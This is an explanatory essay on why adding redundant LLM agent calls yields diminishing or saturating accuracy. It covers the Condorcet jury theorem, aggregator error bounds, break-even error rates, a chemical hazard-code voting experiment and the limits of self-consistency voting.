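# Why redundancy across several agents saturates when the aggregator is imperfect

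## Agents, votes and the step that combines them

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that gets a question wrong on one attempt may get it right on the next. Many AI systems exploit this by putting the same question to one model several times, or to several different models, and reducing the answers to one. Moonshot AI's language model *Kimi K2 Thinking* has a setting called Heavy Mode that runs eight attempts at a question in parallel, then combines the outputs into one result. The search company Perplexity does this with models from different vendors. According to the trade outlet CIOL, its Model Council sends a query to three models at once, and a separate model reviews the responses and produces a single answer.

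An *agent call* is one run of a model, or of an agent built on a model, on a question. It gives one answer, which may be wrong. *Redundancy* means giving the same question to N agent calls so that some can make up for the errors of others. The *aggregator* is the step that turns the N outputs into the system's single output. Having many agents does not by itself make a system redundant. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a system that takes a vote among its agents, and so survives the failure of a few, with one in which the failure of any single agent makes the whole system fail.

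Aggregators fall into three families. Vote counting returns the most common answer across the calls; when all the calls are samples from one model, this is called *self-consistency*. Selection by a checker runs a test or a scoring model on the candidates and returns one that does well. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this alternative to voting. Synthesis gives all the outputs to a language model, which writes one answer from them, as in Model Council.

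Each family of aggregators can lose correct answers in its own way. In a vote, a correct answer can be outvoted. A checker could in principle pick out a correct answer that only one call in fifty produced, but it has to recognise that answer among the other forty-nine, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calls the selection problem. Methods that merge a model's own solutions can discard correct ones, according to *$V_1$* (2026).

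### Diminishing returns and saturation

As N grows, accuracy can show *diminishing returns* or *saturation*, which look much alike on a chart. Diminishing returns means that each call adds less accuracy than the one before. Saturation means that accuracy approaches a limit below 100% however many calls the system makes.

Two hypothetical systems both start at 70% accuracy, and in each, every batch of extra calls adds half as much accuracy as the batch before. In the first system, the initial batch adds 15 percentage points, so accuracy rises to 85%, 92.5%, 96.25% and on towards 100%. In the second, the initial batch adds 10 points, so accuracy rises to 80%, 85%, 87.5% and on towards 90%. Returns diminish in both systems, but only the second saturates, because its accuracy levels off below 100%. Spending more on calls can bring the first system to any accuracy short of 100%, though each further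 point costs more, while no amount of spending can bring the second to 95%.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a well-designed method should keep improving as its compute budget grows. Both made-up systems improve in this way, so this criterion does not separate the two cases either.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The cleanest example of diminishing returns without saturation comes from the theory of juries. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied how often a majority is right when each member is right more often than not. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, and Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, spell out the premises of his theorem in slightly different lists. For agent calls they come to this:

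- The question has exactly two possible answers, one of them right, and every call picks one.
- The calls are independent: knowing that one of them is right does not change the probability that another is.
- Every call has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- The aggregator counts the votes without error and returns the majority answer.

*Majority accuracy*, written $M_N$, is the probability that more than half of N calls are correct. Under these premises, and for odd N, it is

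$$M_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k calls are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. Under the conditions of the Condorcet jury theorem, $M_N$ rises from each odd N to the next and tends to 1 as N grows.

Restricting N to odd numbers avoids ties. If a coin flip settles ties, an even panel is as accurate as the odd panel one call smaller, so adding a fourteenth call does not improve accuracy. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate a majority accuracy of 0.938 for fourteen advisers with p = 0.7, and thirteen advisers reach the same figure. It therefore makes sense to count the gains in pairs of calls.

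Accuracy tends to 1 as votes are added because of the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry compares the votes to tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses the share of right votes settles near p, and since p is above one half, the right side ends up with the majority. Convergence is also fast. Tian and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability of a wrong majority by $e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$. For p = 0.7 and 101 calls, that is about 0.03%. The bound is loose for small panels (at eleven calls it is 41%, while the true error rate is below 8%), so exact numbers are needed for the panel sizes that real systems use.

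### What two more votes add

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, work out exactly what happens when a panel of 2n−1 calls grows by two. Usually nothing happens. If one side leads by three votes or more, two new votes cannot overturn it. The result can change only when a single vote separates the sides. If the wrong answer leads by one, two new right votes rescue the panel, and that has probability $p^2$. If the right answer leads by one, two new wrong votes sink it, with probability $(1-p)^2$. Weighting each case by how often it arises and subtracting the losses from the rescues gives the increment:

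$$M_{2n+1} - M_{2n-1} = \binom{2n-1}{n}\,[p(1-p)]^n\,(2p-1).$$

The net gain from adding two calls to a majority vote is positive whenever p, the probability that a single call is right, is above one half, so accuracy rises. Take the step from one call to three with p = 0.7. The first call is wrong 30% of the time, and two more calls are both right in 49% of those cases, which adds 14.7 points. The first call is right 70% of the time, and two more calls are both wrong in 9% of those cases, which subtracts 6.3 points. The net gain is 8.4 points, which brings accuracy to 78.4%.

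The formula also shows that the gains shrink because close votes become rarer as the panel grows. It is the product of two factors. The first, $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, is the net gain from two more calls when the panel's vote is decided by one vote. This gain is the same at every panel size, because the other votes cancel in pairs and the leading answer is right with probability p, just as it is with a single call. The second factor, $\binom{2n-1}{n}[p(1-p)]^{n-1}$, is the probability that the panel's vote is decided by one vote, and it falls as calls are added. With p = 0.7, three calls split two to one 63% of the time, while eleven calls split six to five only 19% of the time.

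The same point in algebra: dividing each increment by the one before it gives $\frac{4n+2}{n+1}\,p(1-p)$. The fraction is always below 4 and p(1−p) is below 1/4, so the ratio is always below 1. Every pair of calls adds less than the previous pair. For p = 0.7 the figures are these:

| Calls (N) | Majority accuracy | Gain from the last two calls | Probability of a one-vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|
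| 1 | 0.700 | – | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.084 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.053 | 0.441 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.037 | 0.324 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.027 | 0.245 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.021 | 0.189 |

Eleven calls cost eleven times as much as one and remove about three quarters of the errors. Getting past 99% accuracy takes 31 calls. The number of calls needed depends heavily on p. With p = 0.8, as Grofman and colleagues point out, thirteen calls are enough for 99%, while with p = 0.6 it takes around 130.

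Accuracy keeps rising towards 100% with each added pair of calls, although the table alone might suggest that it levels off around 95%. Shteingart and colleagues sum the increments to infinity and get exactly 1−p, the whole distance from a single call's accuracy to certainty. With p = 0.7 there are 30 points to gain, and the five pairs in the table supply 22 of them. The error rate shows the pattern more clearly. At p = 0.7 each new pair removes at least 16% of the remaining errors, however large the panel already is, so the error rate approaches zero. In a system that saturates, some errors never go away, and the share that each new pair removes falls towards zero. With enough measurements, a plot of the error rate on a logarithmic scale would show a roughly straight descent without saturation and a flat line with it.

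A cleverer way of combining the votes would not avoid the diminishing returns, which occur even with a perfect aggregator. Shteingart and colleagues prove that, when both answers are equally likely beforehand, the majority rule makes the fewest errors of any rule that sees only these votes.

### Which premises can fail

If all the premises hold, accuracy approaches 100% as agents are added, so a system that levels off at 90% must violate at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to human groups. It regards the infallibility of huge crowds as untenable and suggests that theorems which reach that conclusion might count as "arguments against their own premises".

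Equal accuracy is one of the premises that can fail without much harm. Grofman and colleagues give a generalised theorem in which the voters' accuracies may differ in any way. As long as the average stays above one half, majority accuracy still tends to 1 as voters are added. However, as Karge notes, each addition is no longer guaranteed to help. Suppose a call that is right 90% of the time gets two partners that are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the first call alone. Anyone who assembles a small panel from a strong model and some cheap ones risks this loss, but unequal accuracy does not by itself create a limit below 100%.

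The restriction to two answers is also mostly a convenience. A question with a numerical answer has many possible wrong answers, and if the wrong votes scatter among them, a right answer with 40% of the votes wins easily. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result in that setting depends on whether the right answer gets more votes than the most popular wrong one.

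The assumption that accuracy is above one half is much less safe. With two possible answers and p below one half, the factor 2p−1 is negative, so each added pair of calls makes the majority less accurate. If each call is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 21.6% of the time, and the accuracy approaches zero as more calls are added. Voting therefore cannot help on questions that a model usually gets wrong. A model's 70% score on a benchmark is an average over questions, and Sasahara and colleagues caution that it is not the p of any particular one.

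Independence is the assumption that researchers question most often. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) took a majority vote among three classifiers, all built on the same model, that were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best classifier. The paper attributes this to weak positive correlation, though the loss of most of the expected gain suggests that the correlation was not so weak. For panels of judge models, the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates that nine judges provided only two effective votes.

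The remaining assumption is that the votes are counted correctly. Grofman and colleagues and Karge both list majority rule among the conditions of the theorem, and both assume that it is applied without error. This is reasonable for a show of hands, or when each agent call returns "yes" or "no" and a few lines of code tally the results. It is a much stronger assumption for a checker that may accept a wrong candidate, or for a language model that reads eight long outputs and writes its own answer. The *aggregator error*, ε, is the probability that the aggregator returns a wrong answer even though its inputs were good enough for a right one. More agent calls can improve the inputs, but they don't by themselves lower ε, so they cannot raise the system's accuracy above the limit set by the aggregator.

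## The limit set by the final step

However many agents a system runs, its user receives one output, and some step has to produce it. The claim that this step limits the whole system rests on three premises:

1. Every output passes through one last step, the aggregator.
2. That step returns a wrong answer with probability at least ε, whatever it receives.
3. ε does not fall as the number of calls, N, grows.

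If all three hold, accuracy cannot exceed 1−ε for any N. The proof is short. Let x stand for a particular set of N outputs, $P_N(x)$ for the probability that the calls produce it, and a(x) for the probability that the aggregator returns the right answer when it receives x. The system's accuracy, $S_N$, is then an average of a(x) over everything the calls might produce:

$$S_N = \sum_x P_N(x)\,a(x) \;\le\; \sum_x P_N(x)\,(1-\varepsilon) = 1-\varepsilon.$$

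Adding or improving calls changes the weights $P_N(x)$, but a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. By premise 2, each of the numbers being averaged is at most 1−ε, and by premise 3 this limit still holds as N grows. The proof assumes nothing about independence, the number of possible answers or the accuracy of the calls. For example, if the aggregator has ε = 0.05, a system of a thousand agents that are always right still has an error rate of at least 5%.

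In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) applied the argument to machines whose parts sometimes fail. The text comes from lectures he gave at Caltech in January 1952 and was published in 1956. In his model, every part, or "neuron", misfires with probability ε, independently of everything else. The whole machine's probability of error cannot be smaller than ε, because a single final neuron produces any given output, and the machine's reliability "cannot be better than the reliability of this last neuron".

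Von Neumann called this "an apparent limitation" because a machine that carries each message on a bundle of lines can avoid it. He also described a more realistic model of error, in which failures depend on one another and on the state of the network, and ε is only an upper limit on each part's error rate. The limitation does not follow from that model, because a last neuron that errs at most 5% of the time might never err in some states. Setting a lower limit on the system's error rate requires a minimum error rate for the last step, which is why premise 2 includes the words "at least".

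### Good inputs and bad inputs

The inequality gives a ceiling but not the path towards it. For that, it helps to sort the aggregator's inputs into good and bad. In a vote, the inputs are good when the majority is right. For a checker that picks one candidate, they are good when at least one candidate is right. Let r be the probability that the aggregator returns a right answer from good inputs, and g the probability that it returns one from bad inputs. Since the inputs are always one or the other,

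$$S_N = r\cdot P(\text{inputs good}) + g\cdot\bigl(1-P(\text{inputs good})\bigr).$$

By the definition of aggregator error, r = 1−ε. If more calls push the probability of good inputs toward 1, the second term approaches zero and accuracy approaches r. For 1−ε to be a ceiling, g must also be no larger than r, which is true of any aggregator that does at least as well with good inputs as with bad ones.

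*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with g = 0. In its model of debating agents, if at least one agent produces the right answer, the aggregator selects it with probability r. Otherwise the system fails. If each of N independent agents is right with probability s, the system is right with probability $r[1-(1-s)^N]$, which tends to r as N grows.

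The ceiling drops quickly when a task has several steps in a row. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) points out that the printed definition applies the aggregator's reliability, r, once to the whole task, but the proofs apply it at every step. With an aggregator at each of d steps, the ceiling is $r^d$. An aggregator that is right 95% of the time therefore limits success on a ten-step task to about 60%, even if the agents always supply a right answer.

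Two special cases cover much of what follows. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the aggregator, with probability ε, returns the opposite of what the majority chose. A flip turns a right majority into a wrong output, so r = 1−ε, but it also turns a wrong majority into a right output, so g = ε. Substituting both, with majority accuracy $M_N$ as the probability of good inputs, gives

$$S_N = (1-\varepsilon)M_N + \varepsilon(1-M_N) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)M_N.$$

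Von Neumann gives the same expression for error rates. If Θ is the probability that at least two of three input lines are wrong, the output is wrong with probability ε+(1−2ε)Θ.

In the other case, a failure of the aggregator is always fatal: the system fails whatever the agents did. A voting program that crashes behaves like this. So, nearly, does an aggregator on a question with many possible answers, where a mistake about a wrong majority will rarely hit on the right answer by luck. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, write $\theta_V$ for the probability that the voter fails and $\Phi_N$ for the probability that too many agents fail for the vote to succeed. The system works only if neither happens, so its accuracy is $(1-\theta_V)(1-\Phi_N)$ and its error is

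$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi_N.$$

They call the first term the failure floor. Extra agents can shrink $\Phi_N$ towards zero and leave $\theta_V$ untouched.

With calls that are right 70% of the time and an aggregator error of 5%, the two cases look like this:

| Calls (N) | Perfect aggregator | Aggregator flips 5% of answers | Aggregator fails fatally 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
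| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.795 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The two imperfect columns differ by $\varepsilon(1-M_N)$, the probability that the majority is wrong and the aggregator flips it to the right answer. This gap closes as wrong majorities become rare, and both columns end at 0.95.

Subtracting the general formula at N from the same formula at N+2 shows what an imperfect aggregator does to the value of further calls:

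$$S_{N+2}-S_N = (r-g)\,\bigl[P_{N+2}(\text{good})-P_N(\text{good})\bigr].$$

Only a fraction r−g of any improvement in the inputs from extra calls reaches the output. In the flipping example r−g is 0.9, so going from one call to three adds 7.6 points instead of the 8.4 a perfect aggregator would add. If r equals g, the output does not depend on the quality of the inputs, and extra calls do not help. If r is below g, more good inputs make the output worse, though von Neumann noted that a part that misfires more than half the time can be used for the opposite function.

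When r and g are constant, successive gains shrink in the same ratio as with a perfect aggregator, so the limit is visible only in the error rate. At p = 0.7, 31 calls bring accuracy above 99% with a perfect aggregator. With the same number of calls, the flipping system still gets about 6% of questions wrong, and further calls can reduce that by only about one percentage point.

Improving the aggregator can therefore help more than adding calls. At eleven calls, two more would raise the flipping system's accuracy by 1.4 points. Cutting the aggregator's error from 5% to 3% would raise it by 1.7 points and lift the limit from 95% to 97%.

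### The break-even error rate

A designer who declines redundancy can run one call and return its answer, with no aggregator at all. That gives accuracy p, which is the figure a redundant system has to beat. For the flipping aggregator the requirement is ε+(1−2ε)M_N > p, and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon < \frac{M_N-p}{2M_N-1}.$$

As N grows, $M_N$ tends to 1 and the right-hand side approaches 1−p from below, where 1−p is the error rate of a single call. The final-step bound explains this limit, because accuracy can never exceed 1−ε and so can exceed p only when ε is below 1−p. With one final step, redundancy improves accuracy only if the aggregator errs less often than a single agent, and at small N it must err a good deal less often.

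The aggregator error rate that redundancy can tolerate depends on how accurate the agents are. With p = 0.7, three calls beat one as long as the aggregator errs less than 14.8% of the time. This threshold rises to 20% with five calls and 26% with eleven, and its limit is 30%. With p = 0.95, the threshold is only 4.3% with three calls and 4.9% with five, and its limit is 5%, so extra calls add almost no tolerance. An aggregator with a 5% error rate raises accuracy to 75.6% when it combines three 70% agents, but lowers it to 94.3% when it combines three 95% agents. Adding more calls cannot bring the second system above the 95% accuracy of a single agent.

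When the aggregator's failures are fatal, the condition is stricter because an aggregator error can no longer turn a wrong majority into a correct answer. The permitted error becomes $1-p/M_N$, which for three calls with p = 0.7 is 10.7% instead of 14.8%. At p = 0.95 the two conditions hardly differ, because wrong majorities are rare.

Hardware engineers met this problem early and found it manageable. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed computers with three copies of each module and circuits that take the majority of their outputs. They put the reliability of the voting circuitry for one module at about 0.999 over one or two hundred hours of operation. If a module fails 1% of the time and a single voter fails 0.1% of the time, the voter causes more failures than the modules do, because at least two of three independent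 modules fail together only about 0.03% of the time. Using three modules and a voter still cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 0.13%.

Redundancy in hardware works because a voting circuit is far simpler than the module it serves. A language model that reads eight answers and writes a ninth lacks this advantage. It may be the same model as the agents, and reading eight answers is not obviously easier than producing one. Whether its error rate is below a single agent's, 1−p, is an open question for each system.

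Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, derive a similar threshold for teams of different models. Their measure of a selector's quality, s, is 0 if it picks candidates at random and 1 if it always picks the best. Expected quality then lies a fraction s of the way from the team's average candidate to its best one. A mixed team beats the strongest single model only if

$$s > \frac{\text{strongest model} - \text{team average}}{\text{team's best candidate} - \text{team average}}.$$

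If the average candidate scores 60, the best candidate 90 and the strongest single model 70 (invented figures), the selector must close at least a third of the gap between the average and best candidates to match the single model. This calculation uses the same algebra as the r, g formula, with graded quality in place of right and wrong. It assumes that quality rises linearly with s, which the paper presents as a modelling choice.

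In an experiment on 42 tasks, one mixed team had a win rate of 0.81 against a single strong model when a judge model selected the output, and 0.50 when a majority vote did. The candidates were equally diverse in both conditions, so the difference is consistent with a threshold in the aggregator. The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the judges that scored the outputs had also helped select them, and the win rates fell by 53 to 67% when fully independent judges did the scoring.

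A larger experiment is also consistent with the prediction that strong agents have little to gain. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with tools, prompts and compute budgets held constant. The accuracy of a single agent was the most robust predictor of whether coordination would help, and above a certain accuracy, adding agents rarely helped. This threshold correctly predicted the result for 94% of the validation configurations on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work. The experiment varied how the agents coordinate but did not isolate the aggregator's error, so the threshold may also reflect other drawbacks of coordination. The break-even condition would lead to such a threshold, but so would strong agents having fewer errors for others to correct.

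### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is the hardest to avoid. If a system returns several answers instead of one, whoever chooses among them becomes the last step. Triplicating the voter still leaves a last step if something has to reduce the three verdicts to one. Tunctürk and colleagues mention reducing the voter's work by sending questions to a human reviewer when the agents disagree. The reviewer is then the last step for those questions, with their own error rate, and the voter's ε applies only to the rest. The gain can still be large if the reviewer errs much less often than the voter would have.

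Premise 2 matters in practice only when ε is appreciable, and ε may be negligible when code counts the votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle requiring over a million moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. MAKER treated each move as a separate small question and sampled answers from a language model until one move had k more votes than any other. It counted two votes as the same only if they matched exactly.

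The run finished without a single error, which puts a tight limit on ε. If the counting step had failed even once in 100,000 moves on average, the chance of a clean run would have been less than one in 20,000. Anchan and Sen state that for a million-step task to succeed with reasonable probability, the failure rate of the vote at each step has to be around one in a million or lower. For an aggregator like this, the bound set by the final step holds but has no practical effect, and any limit on the system comes from the votes themselves.

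Exact matching works here because a move has one standard form. Two correct proofs, programs or summaries seldom agree word for word, so exact matching would split the votes among them. Meyerson and colleagues note that a language model could judge whether two outputs are equivalent. That would extend voting to many more tasks, but the aggregator could again make mistakes.

Premise 3 can fail even when premises 1 and 2 hold at each particular N. For example, an aggregator might report the majority answer in lopsided votes but the minority answer in a fifth of votes decided by a margin of one. With p = 0.7 and three calls, close votes are common, and the aggregator reports the wrong answer for 11% of correct majorities. With eleven calls, close votes are rarer, and the figure falls to 3%. As N grows, the aggregator's error rate tends to zero and accuracy tends to 100%.

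With three calls, this system is right 73.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the system whose aggregator flips 5% of all answers. With eleven calls, it is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 88.0%. Someone who tested both systems only at three calls would therefore choose the less accurate one for a large panel. MAKER's rule of waiting until one answer leads by k votes has a related advantage, because it never settles a vote by a smaller margin. An aggregator can also become less accurate with more inputs, for instance if it is a language model that has to read all of them.

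Experiments with judge models suggest that some aggregator error has little to do with margins. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rank candidate solutions without seeing which were correct, and measured how often it placed a right one above a wrong one. The judge did worse than chance on questions that the generating model almost never got right, and much better on questions that the generating model got right more often. The pattern persisted when every pool held exactly two right candidates and six wrong ones, so the scarcity of right answers in the pools for harder questions doesn't fully explain it.

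The difficulty therefore seems to lie partly in the question. Where a model rarely succeeds, its right and wrong solutions are also hard to tell apart, and more calls to the same model would not change that. This supports premise 3 for such judges, at least on a given question, but does not test it directly because the fixed pools did not vary in size. It also means that a single ε for a benchmark is an average over questions on which the aggregator may be nearly perfect or nearly useless.

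An aggregator that can solve the question itself sometimes returns a right answer when every input is wrong, so g is well above zero. This does not change the ceiling as long as g stays below r, but it means extra calls add less accuracy. With r = 0.95, g = 0.5, and calls that are right 70% of the time, accuracy is 81.5% with one call and 91.5% with eleven. The flipping aggregator, which has the same ceiling, goes from 68.0% to 88.0%. The more capable aggregator is more accurate at both sizes but gains half as much from the ten additional calls.

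Comparing such a system with a single agent at 70% would overstate the benefit of redundancy, since much of the improvement comes from the aggregator's own ability. A fairer baseline is the aggregator model answering the question alone. If it scores 92% that way, the eleven calls have slightly reduced accuracy.

### Is the bound a tautology?

A sceptic could object that this limit is true by definition. If ε is the final step's error rate, then "accuracy cannot exceed 1−ε" means only that the system is wrong whenever its final step is wrong.

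As a criticism of the inequality this is fair, and I would not want to defend it as a discovery.

An accuracy plateau at 88% does not establish that the aggregator's error is 12%, because an error rate inferred this way would fit any plateau, including one caused by errors the agents share. The r, g formula predicts something only when its terms come from a source other than the curve it is supposed to explain.

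The three quantities in the formula are measured separately. Scoring the agents' outputs against an answer key, before any aggregation, gives the probability of good inputs at each N. Running the aggregator on stored sets of good inputs gives r, and running it on stored sets of bad ones gives g. The formula then predicts accuracy at a panel size where the whole system has not yet been run, and running it at that size can show the prediction to be wrong. Suppose r = 0.95 and g = 0.05 when measured with three calls, and 92% of eleven-call panels have a right majority. The formula predicts 88% accuracy for eleven calls. A result well above that, beyond sampling error, would show that r or g had changed with N, as they do for the aggregator that errs only on close votes.

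"Good" inputs have to be defined first, because the definition determines whether a lost question counts as a bad input or as an error made afterwards. Ji and colleagues ran 2,450 medical questions through several arrangements of agents, including a plain majority vote over five answers. Across these arrangements, accuracy was 41 to 42%, while the share of questions with at least one right initial answer was 13 to 14 points higher. If one right answer makes the inputs good, r was at most about 0.76, and the steps after the initial answers lost roughly a quarter of the questions they could have got right. If good inputs require a right majority, the plain vote made no errors, and the questions it lost count as bad inputs. Both definitions are valid, but a value of ε is hard to interpret unless the definition is given.

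The same researchers also isolated the aggregator by storing 81,390 pools of candidate answers and applying different selection rules to identical pools. Majority voting was right 63.8% of the time, and rules that combined the vote with a judge's ranking were right about 70.9% of the time. Because the candidates were the same, the roughly seven-point difference came entirely from the final step.

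Even when measured carefully, a value of r from a small panel overstates the ceiling if the aggregator is weakest on the questions that agents find hardest, as Ji and colleagues found for their judge. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and on these the inputs are always good and the aggregator never fails. On the other half, the inputs are good 60% of the time, and the aggregator succeeds on 60% of those cases. Pooling all the cases with good inputs gives r = 0.85. But if more calls made the inputs good on every question, accuracy would reach only 80% (taking g as zero), because the newly good inputs would all come from the hard half.

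### Three models reading chemical hazard codes

Tunctürk and colleagues applied the failure-floor formula to a working system that takes a chemical substance and returns the codes of the hazard statements the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One agent finds the agency's page on the substance, another turns the page into images, and a third extracts the codes from the images. The experiment added redundancy at the third step by having three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B) each read the same saved pages. A vote kept every code that a majority of them reported. An answer counted as correct only if its set of codes exactly matched the agency's record.

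The three models each processed nine substances ten times, and server errors invalidated three of the 270 calls. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 calls, Gemini failed in 7 of 87, and Qwen failed in 30 of 90. All the failures occurred on the seven substances with more than one hazard statement.

From these counts the researchers estimated how often the voted system would fail, under the assumption that one use in five involves a substance with a single hazard statement. They give ranges, which show how far the estimate moves with the prior assumptions and leave out sampling error. They did not measure the voter's error. They set it to five values between 0 and 0.10 and computed the result for each, here with the three models failing independently:

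| Assumed voter error | Estimated failure rate of the voted system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.47–6.11% |
| 0.001 | 3.57–6.20% |
| 0.01 | 4.43–7.05% |
| 0.05 | 8.30–10.80% |
| 0.10 | 13.12–15.50% |

On the same basis, the best model, GPT-5-mini, fails 0.05 to 3.61% of the time alone, and the middle model fails 8.22 to 12.63%. So even with a flawless voter, the vote does not clearly match the best model. The estimate counts a run as failed when any two models fail, so the two weaker models can outvote GPT-5-mini, just as two mediocre calls can outvote a strong one. The vote fails less often than the middle model when the voter is reliable, but it loses most of that advantage at a voter error of 5%. At 10%, the vote is worse than the middle model across the whole range.

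Every row is calculated by applying the formula to the row for a perfect voter, so these figures illustrate the floor but cannot confirm it. They do show that, in this system, an aggregator error rate of one in a thousand is negligible, while a rate of one in twenty determines whether redundancy was worth having over an ordinary model.

The actual votes did better than the estimate. Voting corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, so 89 of the 90 voted answers were right. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although independent failures would have coincided about three times on the multi-hazard substances. This is weak evidence because the failures clustered by substance. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, and there is a four-in-seven chance that these would not overlap.

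The vote's only failure came from the combining rule. On one of the ten runs for acetone, Gemini's call failed with a server error. The rule then kept only the codes that both remaining models listed. GPT-5-mini, which never failed, supplied the complete list, but the other model left out a code, so the vote discarded that code. The researchers' model of the system did not include this fallback. They conclude that a combining rule needs testing like any other component, including what it does when an agent is missing, and that a redundant system should be compared with the best single agent available.

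One failure in 90 votes is too little data to estimate the true rate well. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 6%, a range that includes both a harmless aggregator and one that cancels most of the benefit of redundancy. The runs are not independent, because ten readings of the same page resemble each other. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they repeated the analysis with each substance as a single observation, the ranges for the voted system and the best model overlapped too much to distinguish the two. The nine substances were also a convenience sample with public classifications, which the models may have seen in training, so some of the right answers may owe more to memory than to reading the page. Logging the voter's own failures over many more substances would replace the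 assumed error rates with an estimate, and Tunctürk and colleagues name this as a next step.

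## What majority voting over one model converges to

A program can count votes correctly and still return a wrong answer, because the most frequent answer can be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer on six calls out of ten, a correct count returns that answer. In the r, g formula, the inputs are good when the right answer has the most votes. A faultless count then has r = 1 and g = 0, so accuracy equals the probability of good inputs. The final-step bound allows such a system to reach 100% accuracy. In practice, accuracy often stays well below that, because on some questions more calls make good inputs less likely.

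Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. They had a language model write out its reasoning before each answer, sampled many solutions to the same problem, and kept only the most frequent final answer. The idea was that sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to many different answers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and of 11.0 and 12.2 points on SVAMP and AQuA, two other sets of mathematical word problems.

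*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced the mathematics model Minerva, compared voting with *coverage*, the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct. Voting stopped improving fairly quickly, while coverage kept rising. The paper's explanation is that more samples stop helping the vote once there are enough to show which answer the model gives most often. If the model gives its top answer with probability $p_1$ and the runner-up with probability $p_2$, at most about $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples will separate the two with roughly 95% confidence. A lead of 40 points needs no more than 25 samples, and a lead of 10 points no more than 400. Further samples are unlikely to change the result, even if it is wrong.

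### Calls are independent only given the question

The Condorcet theorem assumes that every call has the same probability p of being right. On a real benchmark, that probability varies by question. The *per-question success rate*, q, is the probability that one call to the model answers a given question correctly. Repeated calls to one model can be independent on any given question and still be strongly correlated across the benchmark, because they all have the same q on each question.

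Suppose that 70% of the questions on a test have q = 0.8 and the other 30% have q = 0.4. A call on a randomly chosen question is right 68% of the time. If the first call is right, the question is more likely to be one of the easy ones, and a second call is right 73% of the time. If the first call is wrong, the second is right only 57.5% of the time. The first result is evidence of how hard the question is, even though neither call influences the other.

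Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, builds a theory of voting on this assumption. Liu's companion paper, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), justifies it with de Finetti's theorem. If the order of the calls carries no information and the calls could continue indefinitely, the results behave exactly as if each question had a fixed success rate and each call were an independent toss of a coin with that bias. The assumption can fail in a working system, for example, Liu notes, when servers reuse hidden state between calls or when calls receive feedback from earlier ones.

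We can therefore infer very little about the effect of voting from a benchmark score of 68%. If every question had q = 0.68, the Condorcet theorem would apply and accuracy would climb towards 100% as N grows. If the model always got the same 68% of questions right and the rest wrong, accuracy would stay at 68% for any N. The mixture of 0.8 and 0.4 falls between these two cases, with a limit of 70%.

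### The limit as calls are added

On a single question, the law of large numbers settles the matter. As N grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the most probable answer wins. Averaged over a benchmark, accuracy tends to the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most likely one. When there are only two possible answers, that is the share of questions with q above one half (plus half of any questions that sit exactly at one half, where the vote stays a coin toss):

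$$\lim_{N\to\infty} S_N = P\left(q>\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,P\left(q=\tfrac12\right).$$

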